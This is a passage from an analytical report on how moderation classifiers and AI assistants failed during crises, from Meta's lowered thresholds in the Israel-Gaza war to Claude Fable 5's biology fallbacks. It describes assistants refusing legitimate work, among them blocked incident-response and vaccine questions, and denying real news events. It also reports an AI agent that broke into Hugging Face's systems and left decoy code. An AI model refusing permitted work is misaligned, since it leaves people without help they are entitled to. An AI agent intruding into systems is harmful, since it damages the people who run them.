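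The first cut was attributed to a surge in Instagram comments, but accounts differ on whether all comments surged or only hateful ones. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which summarizes the Journal's article, describes a five- to tenfold increase in "comments" from Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories, alongside an increase in violent content. Read literally, that means all comments. But the Journal's article, *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023), opens with a surge in hateful comments, and Shtaya also describes a rise in hateful ones, so the five- to tenfold figure probably refers to those. No public count shows how much the total rose.

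Judging the new threshold requires knowing whether only hateful comments increased or all comments did. Suppose the classifier is calibrated, so that among comments scored at 40% there are two hateful ones for every three harmless ones. If hateful comments rise sixfold while harmless ones stay level, and both kinds look as they did before, there are now twelve hateful comments for every three harmless ones at that score. A comment scored at 40% then has an 80% chance of being hateful, and the lower threshold keeps the old level of certainty. But if all comments rise sixfold together, 60% of the comments scored at 40% are still harmless, and the lower threshold hides them too.

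By the same reasoning, hateful comments would have had to increase twelvefold for a 25% threshold to keep the old certainty. This assumes that harmless comments looked the same as before the war, but many people were now mourning the dead, arguing about the bombing and quoting threats they had received. It also assumes that the classifier was calibrated for Palestinian Arabic, which BSR's findings make doubtful. Without such an increase in hateful comments, Meta was accepting three wrongly hidden comments for each hateful one it caught among those scoring 25%.

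According to Ynetnews, a Meta spokesperson said the first cut had not worked as well in the Palestinian territories because more Palestinian comments broke the rules, so the company had to lower the threshold further to get results similar to those elsewhere. Another possible explanation is that the classifier scored much of the abuse in the Palestinian dialect too low, which would have left more of it visible. Schechner and colleagues reported that Meta's tools struggled with the dialect. In that case, the second cut would have made up for a weak classifier but also hidden more harmless comments. Some Meta employees objected internally that the company was breaking its public promise to apply its rules equally.

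The comparison between places may also have been misleading. Shtaya reports that Meta admitted internally, soon after October 7, that it wasn't using its Hebrew hostile-speech classifier on Instagram comments because there was too little data. Lowering the threshold has no effect on comments that no classifier has scored. If Meta used the same automated scores to measure how much hostility remained, Hebrew comments would also have looked less hostile than they were.

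### A hospital video and a hostage video

Meta lowered the thresholds for removing posts as well as for hiding comments, but it has not published the figures for posts. The Oversight Board described these changes in two decisions published in December 2023. The changes covered classifiers for graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying, and applied to content from Israel and Gaza in every language. Meta told the Board that it had put safety first during an exceptional surge of violent content. It aimed to miss fewer harmful posts where it had too few human reviewers.

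The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision concerns a video that an Instagram user posted in the second week of November. The video shows dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza City. The caption condemned the attack and tagged news and human rights organisations. Meta's automated systems removed the post as graphic violence. They also rejected the user's appeal, without any person having looked at the post, because the classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that it broke the rules.

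After the Board chose the case, Meta reviewed the video again. Its rule banned videos of visible internal organs outside medical settings, and Meta couldn't tell whether this video showed any. Meta added that even if it did, the video should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user had shared it to raise awareness. The caption stated that purpose, but Meta's automated systems did not appear to be set up to add a warning screen based on such context. The written rule also didn't allow reviewers to add one to videos of internal organs.

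The Board wrote that the lower threshold may have made the error more likely. But Meta called the post's score high, so the classifier might have removed it under the old threshold too. The appeal is stronger evidence of a design fault, because a classifier that decides appeals against its own removals will usually repeat its mistakes, especially those made with high confidence.

In the second case, a rule suited the first days of the emergency but not the following weeks. The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* decision concerns a video of a woman pleading for her life as Hamas militants drive her away. A Facebook user posted it about a week after the attack and urged people to watch it to understand what had happened. Meta banned footage showing visible victims at the moment of a designated terrorist attack, even when the user condemned the attack. Its software removed the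 post because the video matched a copy in Meta's bank of prohibited material.

The removal was correct under the rule, and the Board agreed that a strict ban was reasonable at first. Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad were broadcasting hostage videos, and people feared they would show executions next. But the main reasons for posting the images in the bank then changed. Families began to share them to win support for the hostages' release, and the Israeli government and news organisations used them to answer people who denied the attacks.

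Meta noticed the change and allowed such posts behind a warning screen from about October 20, but only from accounts on a list that guarantees extra human review. It wasn't sure it had enough reviewers to offer the exception to everyone. This gave large media organisations on the list more freedom to post the video than an ordinary relative of a hostage. Meta extended the exception to all accounts on November 16, for new posts only, and announced the change on December 5. The Board found that Meta should have acted sooner.

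On December 11, more than two months after the attack, Meta still had not restored its thresholds to their earlier levels. By then it had applied one lesson from 2021 by withholding strikes when a post merely matched the bank. This protected users' accounts but didn't bring back their posts. In the weeks after October 7, the Board received almost three times as many appeals a day about the Middle East and North Africa, according to the Associated Press' *Meta's Oversight Board reversed initial decisions to remove 2 videos* (2023). The increase could reflect more posts as well as more errors, so it doesn't show how much accuracy fell.

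### What Human Rights Watch collected

Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) contains the largest outside collection of suspected false blocks. In October 2023, the organisation asked social media users, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, to send evidence of censorship of any viewpoint on Israel and Palestine. By November 28 it had received 1,285 reports. Its researchers checked screenshots, notices from Meta and the surrounding discussion, and excluded cases that had too little evidence or involved posts that might incite violence or hatred. They kept 1,050 cases, of which 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestinians and one involved support for Israel.

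These figures can't show how Meta's errors were divided between the two sides, because people chose whether to send in their cases. Human Rights Watch warns that its collection doesn't reflect the overall distribution of censorship. Its researchers relied on users' screenshots and couldn't see the classifier's scores. The collection is better evidence of which kinds of harmless posts Meta suppressed, because the same patterns recur in hundreds of cases.

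Particular words or symbols appear to have triggered many of the wrongful blocks. Human Rights Watch documented hundreds of cases in which Meta acted on a neutral mention of Hamas, even though Meta's policy permitted news reports and neutral discussion. In one case, Instagram removed a reposted news item that quoted Gaza's health ministry on the evacuation of a children's hospital, presumably because the ministry is part of the Hamas-led government. Instagram also hid some comments that contained only Palestinian flag emojis. A Meta spokesperson said the company hid the flag only in certain offensive contexts, such as comments mocking someone's death.

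Other removals cited rules that plainly didn't apply. Meta removed the phrases "Ceasefire Now" and "Free Palestine" as spam, the reason it gave most often across the collection. A spam filter may react when many accounts post the same short phrase within hours, as people also do when they join a protest. Meta removed pictures of clothed, dead Palestinians under its rule on nudity and sexual activity. In over 300 cases, users couldn't appeal the restriction because the appeal function was missing or didn't work.

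The lower thresholds can't account for most of this. According to the Oversight Board, they applied to content from Israel and Gaza, but the posts Human Rights Watch collected were mainly in English and came from more than 60 countries. Restoring the old thresholds would not have helped a user in Canada who wrote neutrally about Hamas. For that, Meta would have had to change its rule on dangerous organisations or the systems that applied it.

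### The hostile posts that stayed up

The evidence that Meta missed hostile Hebrew posts consists mostly of examples and leaked documents. Users told Human Rights Watch that Instagram had reviewed and left up comments, including one that called for Gaza to become a parking lot and one that hoped Israel would wipe Palestine off the map. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly censors comments with the Palestinian flag emoji on Instagram* describes a search for a Hebrew hashtag meaning roughly "erase Gaza" that returned dozens of posts. These examples show that hostile posts remained visible, but not what share of them Meta missed.

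The company itself may not have known that share. Internal documents from spring 2024, described in The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024), show that Meta had human experts grade samples of its moderation decisions in languages such as English, Arabic and Thai. The documents describe this grading as "unfeasible" for some decisions on Hebrew content because there was no translation. A former employee blamed a shortage of Hebrew-speaking reviewers. Meta replied that it had several ways to measure accuracy in Hebrew, including checks by Hebrew speakers. According to the documents, Meta also had no process for removing images from the matching bank when a later decision made them acceptable, although Meta said removing an item was relatively easy.

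Jewish groups also complained that Meta missed harmful posts. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, said Meta had acted on only 23% of the antisemitic posts flagged to it, the Sun Journal reported. That figure depends on the league's own judgment of which posts broke the rules. But the figure and the Hebrew examples together make it hard to argue that Meta's stricter settings made up for the false blocks by catching harmful posts reliably.

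In 2022, BSR recommended that Meta improve how it routes Arabic posts by dialect. Meta (2025) reports that it began detecting the dialect of these posts and sending them to the reviewers most likely to understand it in November 2024, two years later. Meta expects this to reduce errors but hasn't published measurements showing that it has. Citing limited resources, it has dropped work on another BSR recommendation, to track how common attacks on particular groups are. Without this tracking, Meta would again have difficulty telling whether antisemitic or anti-Muslim posts had increased in a new war.

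### When the reviewers went home in 2020

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic in March 2020 changed what people posted, but YouTube's loss of reviewers was more sudden. Its software normally flagged many suspicious videos for people to check. When the company reduced the number of staff in its offices, it announced that automated systems would begin to remove more videos without human review. In effect, many borderline videos no longer went to a person before a decision was made.

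YouTube later said that, with fewer reviewers, it had chosen to take down more harmless videos rather than leave up more harmful ones. It accepted lower accuracy in especially sensitive areas, and removals for suspected violent extremism and for harm to children more than tripled. The table gives rounded totals from YouTube's transparency reports.

| 2020 | Videos removed | Removals appealed | Videos reinstated | Share of appeals that succeeded |
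|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25% |
| April to June | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 49% |

Users appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, so the higher success rate probably doesn't come from a sudden change in who appealed. It suggests a larger share of the removals were mistakes, though the true share is unknown. The videos reinstated from April to June were 1.4% of those removed, but many people with a wrongly removed video never appeal. The 49% success rate likely far overstates the share of mistakes among all removals, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case.

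YouTube prepared for these errors by assigning extra staff to appeals. It also generally withheld strikes when software removed a video without human review, unless it was highly confident that the video broke the rules. By September it was bringing more human reviewers back. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that machines were less precise than people, who were better at the finer judgments needed for hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. Removals from July to September fell to about 7.9 million.

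Losing reviewers can also cause platforms to miss more harmful posts, as happened at Facebook that same spring. Facebook reported acting on fewer posts about suicide and self-injury because it had fewer people to review them. It relied on reviewers to find such posts and add them to the banks that its software used to find copies. Facebook removed less in areas where its software depended more heavily on people, whereas YouTube relied on its software in place of reviewers and removed too much.

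One emergency measure from 2020 was still causing errors more than three years later. At the start of the pandemic, Meta began automatically closing many user reports, except those that looked high-risk, to save reviewers' time. The Oversight Board's *Sudan's Rapid Support Forces Video Captive* describes how this affected a report about a video from the war in Sudan. A Facebook user posted the video on August 27, 2023. It showed armed men displaying a captive and threatening their opponents. The men belonged to the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that Meta had added to its list of dangerous organisations 16 days earlier.

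Meta's automated systems missed the violation. Three users reported the video, but the ranking system gave it low scores for severity and for the number of people likely to see it, so nobody reviewed it. One user appealed, and Meta automatically closed the appeal under its pandemic rule. Meta removed the video only after the Oversight Board brought it to the company's attention in October.

The Board suspected a gap in the training data and asked Meta to check whether its video classifier had been trained on enough examples from different conflicts, languages and dialects. The group's new listing may also have contributed, because posting its statements had not violated that rule three weeks earlier and older training labels would have been out of date. The low ranking made the error worse because the system's own prediction of severity determined whether a person would review its decision.

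### The Christchurch video, 2019

On March 15, 2019, a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. The broadcast lasted 17 minutes. Fewer than 200 people watched it live, and the first report came 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video after the New Zealand police contacted the company. By then, the video had about 4,000 views.

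Guy Rosen, then a vice-president at Facebook, explained a few days later why the company's classifier had not detected the video. Such a system needs many thousands of examples to learn a type of content. Facebook had enough examples of nudity, terrorist propaganda and many kinds of graphic violence, but very few of a massacre filmed from the killer's point of view.

Rosen also described an extreme case of the base-rate problem, which more sensitive settings would not have solved. Software can confuse a real shooting seen over the barrel of a gun with a video game, and people broadcast enormous numbers of games. If the classifier flagged thousands of them, reviewers might miss the one real attack among the false alarms.

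The explanation came from Facebook, which had failed to stop the broadcast, and outsiders couldn't test the classifier. But it fits what Facebook did later in 2019, when it arranged to get footage from police firearms training in Britain and the United States, filmed from the officers' point of view. Facebook wanted to use the footage to train its systems to tell real shootings from games and films, because broadcasts of real shootings are too rare to supply enough examples.

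Facebook's handling of reports also contributed to the failure. It urgently reviewed videos that had recently been live if a user reported them for suicide. The first user to report the Christchurch video chose a different reason, so the report went through a slower procedure.

Once Facebook knew about the video, it could block copies by matching them, without needing a classifier to identify what they showed. In the first 24 hours it removed about 1.5 million copies, more than 1.2 million of them at upload. The other roughly 300,000 got past the upload check. People had cropped the video, filmed it from a screen or edited it in other ways, and Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions.

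### An invented attack on Haifa, 2025

During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Meta missed a widely seen post even though its emergency procedures were active. *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* summarises the Oversight Board's decision on the case. On June 15, two days into the war, a user in the Philippines posted an AI-generated video to a Facebook page that presented itself as a news source. The video appeared to show heavily damaged buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa, with text claiming that the pictures were live.

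The post received more than 700,000 views, and several commenters pointed out that the video was fake. Six users reported it to Meta, but nobody at the company reviewed it, and none of Meta's independent fact-checking partners assessed it. The post had no label saying that AI had made the video.

Whether this counts as a missed harm depends partly on which rule is applied. Meta told the Board that it removes misinformation that directly contributes to a risk of imminent physical harm, and that this post did not. The Board agreed that the post could stay up but found that Meta should have added its "High Risk AI" label, because the video could mislead the public about an important matter at a critical time. Meta didn't think the post needed any AI label.

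Meta would have struggled to label it even if it had wanted to. For video, its ordinary AI label depended on users admitting that they had used AI or, rarely, on someone passing the case to a specialist policy team. Someone passing off an invented attack as news has no reason to admit using AI. The main weakness was therefore the lack of a routine way to recognise this kind of deception at the scale of a war, rather than a wrong score near the threshold.

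Meta's matching of fact-checked posts may also have failed. Agence France-Presse had already identified a very similar TikTok video as AI-generated. When a fact-checker rates a post, Meta can extend the rating only to identical or nearly identical copies, which the Board thought might explain why the Facebook post received no rating. Looser matching would catch more edited copies of a fake, but it could also apply the rating to genuine footage of the same city.

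Meta's clearest miss was the account behind the post. After the Board asked about the page, Meta investigated, disabled three linked accounts for inauthentic behaviour and for artificially attracting engagement, and removed the page and the video. The page had been eligible to earn money from its viewers. Meta could have acted on these signals during the war, because they didn't depend on recognising AI-generated images or knowing what had happened in Haifa.

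Meta said it "welcomed" the decision, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs new rules for AI-generated content*. Reviewing the posts that users report most would not have found the fake video of Haifa. In a 2024 decision on the slogan "From the river to the sea", the Oversight Board described a pro-Palestinian image that had about 8 million views and reports from 937 users. Meta's reviewers had found that the image broke no rule. Users reported it about 14 times as often per view as the Haifa video.

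## When AI assistants refused during outbreaks, attacks and breaking news

When an AI assistant refuses a request, usually only the person who asked knows about it, whereas followers may notice a wrongly removed post and campaigners can collect the case. Most of the evidence on refusals in emergencies therefore comes from users who published their own experience, often without the exact prompt or model name. The best measurement is a study of 500 health questions, which three researchers could code only because they worked quickly in the four days after a model's release.

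### The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of its systems and moved through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. After the company's monitoring detected the intrusion, its security team had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct their order, identify which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

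According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent this material to leading AI models hosted by commercial providers. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and code for exploiting security flaws. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight (publicly downloadable) model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Running it on Hugging Face's own machines also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data inside the company. With the help of AI, the team finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

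This is good evidence that guardrails blocked legitimate work during an attack, because the people doing that work published the account within days. Rob T. Lee, a security specialist writing for the training organisation SANS, gives the same account. But Lee co-wrote a review that Hugging Face's own team checked, so the two accounts aren't independent. Neither account includes the names of the hosted models, the prompts or the number of refusals. Hugging Face mentions several models and providers, while Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, mentions only one unnamed model. It is also unclear how much time the team lost before it switched.

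Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that responders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an incident. Delangue has a commercial interest in this argument, since his company's business depends on open models. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, went further and said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. The incident doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because it shows that the limits hindered one defender but not how many attackers they stopped. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

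The company attributes the refusals to guardrails that could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. This is plausible because a log of an attack consists largely of attack commands. According to Lee, the agent had also left behind harmless code that looked just like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Even the responders couldn't tell this code from real rootkits, and they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies. A guard model that recognised attack material in the log therefore probably classified the content correctly but lacked information about the sender.

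The team asked for a timeline rather than a new attack, which was one clue to who was asking. A guard model could give more weight to the task and less to the attached material. But an attacker can also ask for an analysis of attack code to find out why it failed, so the task alone doesn't show who is asking.

### Vaccine questions during the hantavirus outbreak

In April 2026, a passenger on the cruise ship Hondius died of hantavirus, a virus carried by rodents. *Lack of U.S. response to hantavirus outbreak worries public health experts* (Emanuel, 2026) reported that the outbreak had reached eight cases, including three deaths, by May 8. That month, in *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, pell, a user of the forum Hacker News, described asking Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 how it would develop a vaccine against the virus. The app paused the chat without giving an answer,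 displayed a notice that its filters occasionally stop normal, safe conversations, and offered to continue with an older model.

pell then started a new session and asked about the virus in general. Claude answered, but the app paused the chat again as soon as the questions turned to a vaccine. A second user got the same result with a question about the Andes virus, the type of hantavirus behind the outbreak. A third had asked another Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, to predict the spread of hantavirus in the United States, and the app paused that chat too.

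These anecdotes are better than most because pell gave the exact question and somebody else repeated the test. They suggest that the name of the virus alone was not enough to cause a block. Nobody in the discussion reported asking the same question about a vaccine for influenza or measles, so the anecdotes don't show whether the outbreak contributed to the block. Scientists have known about hantaviruses for decades, so the word was probably not new to the classifier. The outbreak mainly gave more people an innocent reason to ask.

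The users disagreed about whether the block was a mistake. One pointed out that public health researchers discuss vaccine design openly in their papers. Another replied that nobody can reliably tell an amateur disease researcher from a would-be bioterrorist without an interview, so Anthropic was right to accept some wrong refusals.

The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal article, makes the more serious claim that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with pathogen information during the outbreak. It gives no details of what they asked. It is also unclear how they were using Claude, because the CDC's parent department had told staff earlier in the year that they would lose access to the model through the department's systems, according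 to Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool*. Any delay does not seem to have led to illness among the people the CDC monitored in the United States, none of whom had developed the disease when the agency ended its response in late June (CDC, 2026).

A researcher in Nigeria described a similar problem with Lassa fever, a viral disease that returns there regularly. The government had called for work on a vaccine, and the researcher wanted to choose a vaccine target based on genetic differences between local strains. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and withheld information. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, gave substantially more help, and the researcher used it to complete the design. The account doesn't include prompts or model versions, so we can't tell whether a better classifier would have allowed the requests or whether the developers meant to block them.

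The researcher asked what a safeguard achieves if people can simply move to another model. That depends on what the blocked model could have added. If the other model is just as helpful, the refusal delays an honest researcher a little and barely hinders a dishonest one. If the blocked model is much more capable, the refusal denies both of them help they can't get elsewhere, which is the argument Anthropic made when it released Claude Fable 5.

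### Claude Fable 5 and the deliberate safety margin

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, while the CDC was still responding to hantavirus and health officials were discussing an Ebola outbreak in Africa (Huynh, 2026, *Trump Admin Bars Key U.S. Researchers From Global Virus Response Talk*). In its launch announcement, Anthropic said most biology and chemistry requests would fall back to Claude Opus 4.8. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic no longer considered that enough, because the new model was better at real laboratory problems and well-resourced groups might try to use it for dangerous research.

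Anthropic expected Fable 5's safeguards to block harmless requests. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made the safety margin much larger for this model than for any earlier one. In the launch announcement, it estimated that the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

That average is a poor guide for people with medical questions. For *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) typed 500 questions into Fable 5 from June 9 to 12, each in a new chat. The questions came from HealthSearchQA, a published collection of health questions people search for. Fable 5's safeguards sent 243 of them, or 48.6%, to Opus 4.8 before any answer appeared, and cut off the answers to another 21 partway through.

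Both figures can be true. If 4% of sessions concern biology, and all of those trigger the safeguards and no others do, the overall trigger rate is only 4%, even though people working on biology can hardly use the model.

The table shows how the rate varied by medical field in Adiniaev and colleagues' test.

| Field | Questions | Sent to the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 36 | 89% |
| Reproduction and pregnancy | 29 | 79% |
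| Infectious disease | 50 | 68% |
| Mental and behavioural health | 19 | 26% |

Some of these groups are small, so their exact order isn't reliable. But particular words made a large difference. The safeguards rerouted 27 of 30 questions that contained "cancer" and all ten that contained "spread", a word many people use when asking about an outbreak. They rerouted "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" but not the same question about high blood pressure. They rerouted only one of 55 questions about diagnosis or treatment.

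This pattern looks like the shortcut in which a topic word triggers a refusal, but the study can't prove it. The questions differed in meaning as well as wording, and the researchers didn't rewrite any question to change only one word. They also took the first 500 questions in alphabetical order, which gave them too many about survival and severity, though adjusting for this hardly changed the overall rate.

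The researchers put the same questions to an older Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which declined 19% of them. It answered 90% of the questions that Fable 5's safeguards had rerouted, and most of the questions it declined had passed those safeguards. The two companies' systems therefore flagged mostly different questions, which makes it harder to argue that the questions themselves were dangerous.

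Many users whose questions were rerouted to Opus 4.8 may still have received a good answer, but Adiniaev and colleagues didn't record its replies. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that when people reached the model through their own software, flagged requests were refused unless the developer had switched on fallback. A hospital that had built a tool on Fable 5 without that setting would have had no answer to a flagged question to show its staff.

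#### What researchers complained about

Scientists who work on disease noticed the safeguards within a day. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported a complaint from Mike Famulare of the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the safeguards switched Famulare to Opus 4.8 at the start of essentially every session, including one where the only user input was "hello!". Famulare said no files or project data were in the model's context. Nobody has published an explanation, and a fault in a single user account could look the same as a fault in the classifier.

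Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, complained that the word "cancer" alone triggered the biology safeguards. Adiniaev and colleagues' results suggest he was nearly right, although Fable 5 did answer "Does a lump mean cancer?"

Some people at Anthropic also thought the settings were too strict. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined the company a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the company knew it would block some benign requests and was already working on improvements.

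Much of the anger in June was about the hidden limit on help with advanced AI development. When Anthropic made this safeguard visible, it warned that users would get more false blocks. The company's reasoning, reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, is that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to cover more ground than a hidden one to remain hard to get around. If this is right, openness about a block can increase false blocks. But a user who doesn't know that an answer has been weakened can't look for a better one, which would be dangerous in an emergency.

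#### Anthropic's case for launching first and refining later

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) gives the company's fullest defence. It says that Anthropic launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked" because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and because harmful and beneficial work can look the same. For example, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Building a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months, including for uses unrelated to biology.

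This argument is stronger than the complaints suggest. If Anthropic had delayed the launch, a person with a question about cancer would have asked Opus 4.8, and after the launch that person was usually sent to Opus 4.8 anyway. So most users of the app were no worse off than they would have been with a delay. The exceptions were people whose answers broke off midway and people whose software received only a refusal.

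The argument is less convincing as a reason to keep such a wide margin for long. It also assumes that the weaker model is good enough for the people sent to it. This is likely for a question about blood pressure, but less certain for a scientist trying to understand a new outbreak, who would benefit most from the stronger model.

Later events support Anthropic's point that the content of a biology request is a poor guide to its purpose. In September 2026, the company described five cases in which it had blocked scientists. One group tried to use Claude for a grant application about mutations in the chikungunya virus. According to NBC News, which Common Dreams quotes, Anthropic suspected that the researchers had ties to a government or military in a banned country, had hidden their location or identity, or both. These suspicions were about the users rather than the biology in their requests.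 Anthropic did not name the researchers or their institutions, as The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* notes, so outsiders can't check whether the suspicions were justified.

#### How the false blocks fell

Cybersecurity safeguards became stricter before they became looser. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12 and brought it back on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier. The company warned that this classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure. Two weeks later, AI models refused requests from Hugging Face's responders. Hugging Face did not name the models it tried, so there is no evidence that Fable 5 was one of them.

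Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block in biology, and described harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic said people would see far fewer fallbacks when asking about symptoms or lab results, and that doctors and nurses would get more help with clinical work.

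If the 85% reduction had applied evenly to the questions in Adiniaev and colleagues' test, the share sent to the weaker model would have fallen from about 49% to 7%. The real figure could be quite different, because Anthropic measured the reduction on its own mix of requests. The company also checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but it did not publish how many the classifier missed before and after the change. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the classifier better separating harmless requests from harmful ones and how much came from a smaller safety margin.

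The new classifier would not have helped the Nigerian researcher much. Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. The company planned programmes to give verified researchers wider access.

The new classifier came 59 days after the launch of Fable 5. The CDC's hantavirus response ended about seven weeks after the agency's first public steps in early May. An operator who starts a similar project on the first day of an outbreak may therefore finish after the outbreak has ended.

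In September, Anthropic replaced the model with Fable 5.1. Anthropic wrote in the system card for that release that it had widened the cybersecurity safety margin again because the model was more capable, but expected fewer false blocks than Fable 5 had at launch. Both could be true if the classifier had become better at recognising clearly harmless work. Logan Kelly, of the software company Waxell, quotes an Anthropic estimate that Claude Code users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Interventions include correct blocks as well as false ones, so the estimate does not show how much false blocks would fall.

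Users could also avoid the biology safeguards by choosing a less capable model. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, another article from DeepLearning.AI, Opus 5 does not reroute biology questions because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field. During an outbreak, a virologist could therefore get more help from Opus 5, the company's second-best model, than from its best one.

### Assistants that denied or avoided the news

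Hugging Face's responders and the people who asked about hantavirus ran into safeguards against misuse. An assistant can also fail on breaking news because the event happened after its training ended. It may refuse to discuss the event or deny that it happened.

After a gunman shot Donald Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania on July 13, 2024, Meta's assistant, Meta AI, would not answer questions about the shooting, and some users accused Meta of political censorship. About two weeks later, Joel Kaplan, then a vice-president at Meta, explained that the refusals were deliberate. Early reports were confused and conspiracy theories were spreading, so Meta had programmed the assistant to give a standard reply rather than risk a false one.

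Kaplan admitted that Meta should have updated this reply sooner. After the update, the assistant still sometimes gave wrong answers, including that the shooting had not happened. Meta's first worry was therefore reasonable, but it kept the block in place after the confusion that justified it had passed. The company gave no figures for unnecessary refusals or wrong answers, saying only that the wrong answers were few.

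Kaplan's statement also described an error on Meta's platforms that week. Fact-checkers had labelled a photograph of the shooting doctored to show the agents around Trump smiling. Meta's matching software then put the same label on the genuine photograph because the two were almost identical. Looser matching might have caught the false video of Haifa in 2025, but it also risks mislabelling genuine images in this way.

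Newer models have continued to deny real events. In November 2025, Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 before its release and could not convince it that the year was 2025. When he showed it news articles, the model dismissed them as AI-generated fakes. Karpathy then realised that the search tool was off. Once it was on, Gemini found the date and accepted it. This is a single informal test, but it is useful because only the model's access to current information changed.

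The test also shows how sensible caution can cause such an error. Developers want their assistants to resist false claims and be suspicious of fabricated evidence. As a result, a model with no record of an event can mistake a true report of it for deception, especially when the event is so surprising that it resembles a hoax.

On January 3, 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Wired asked several chatbots about it that morning. Gemini and Claude searched the web and confirmed the news, but ChatGPT flatly denied that the United States had invaded Venezuela or captured Maduro. ChatGPT could also search the web, so it presumably answered from its training data because nothing in the question prompted a search.

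Access to live information doesn't always help either. After a gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, xAI's Grok told some users on X that the video of the shooting was an edited joke and that Kirk was fine. Grok could read recent posts on X, but in the first hours those posts included jokes, rumours and denials as well as accurate reports.

These examples became known because they were striking, so they don't show how often assistants deny real events. Not all of them are safety classifier errors, though a language model that checks posts for misinformation can make the same mistake.

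### Three different causes

Only some of these refusals happened because a system failed to recognise something new. The table groups the refusals by their most likely cause and grades the evidence that each one happened as described.

| Case | Most likely main cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | The guardrails did not know who was asking | Good: a first-hand account, but without prompts or model names |
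| Hantavirus vaccine questions, May 2026 | Deliberate margin, and no knowledge of who was asking | Fair: an exact prompt, which a second user repeated |
| CDC researchers, May 2026 | Unclear | Weak: a second-hand report without details |
| Lassa fever vaccine research | Deliberate margin, and no knowledge of who was asking | Weak: one account without prompts |
| Fable 5 and biology, June to August 2026 | Deliberate margin | Strong: the developer's own statements and a test with 500 questions |
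| Meta AI's refusals, July 2024 | Deliberate block in response to a new event | Strong: Meta's own explanation |
| Denials of real events, 2024 to 2026 | Novelty | Good that they happened, but no error rates |

The causes can overlap. A developer often sets a wide margin because it doesn't know who is asking, and Meta blocked a topic because it expected its model to handle a new event badly. Novelty could also have contributed to the biology blocks, even though the published accounts show no sign of it. Testing this would require asking the same questions about a familiar disease and a newly prominent one, and comparing the results before and during an outbreak.

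What an operator should do depends on why the model refused. If the model denies that the event happened, current information about it can correct the model. That information would not have helped Hugging Face's responders, because their log would have looked like an attack however well the guard model understood it. They needed a provider that had verified them in advance or, as they concluded, a capable model ready to run on their own machines. If a developer has chosen to block harmless requests as a safety margin, the classifier may be working as intended, and someone with authority over that margin has to decide whether it still makes sense during the emergency.

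## Detecting that the classifier no longer fits

The correct labels that show a classifier's mistakes usually arrive days later, after reviewers have worked through appeals or graded a sample. An emergency can do much of its damage on the first day, so operators watch signals that don't require labels and use the few labels they can get quickly to interpret those signals.

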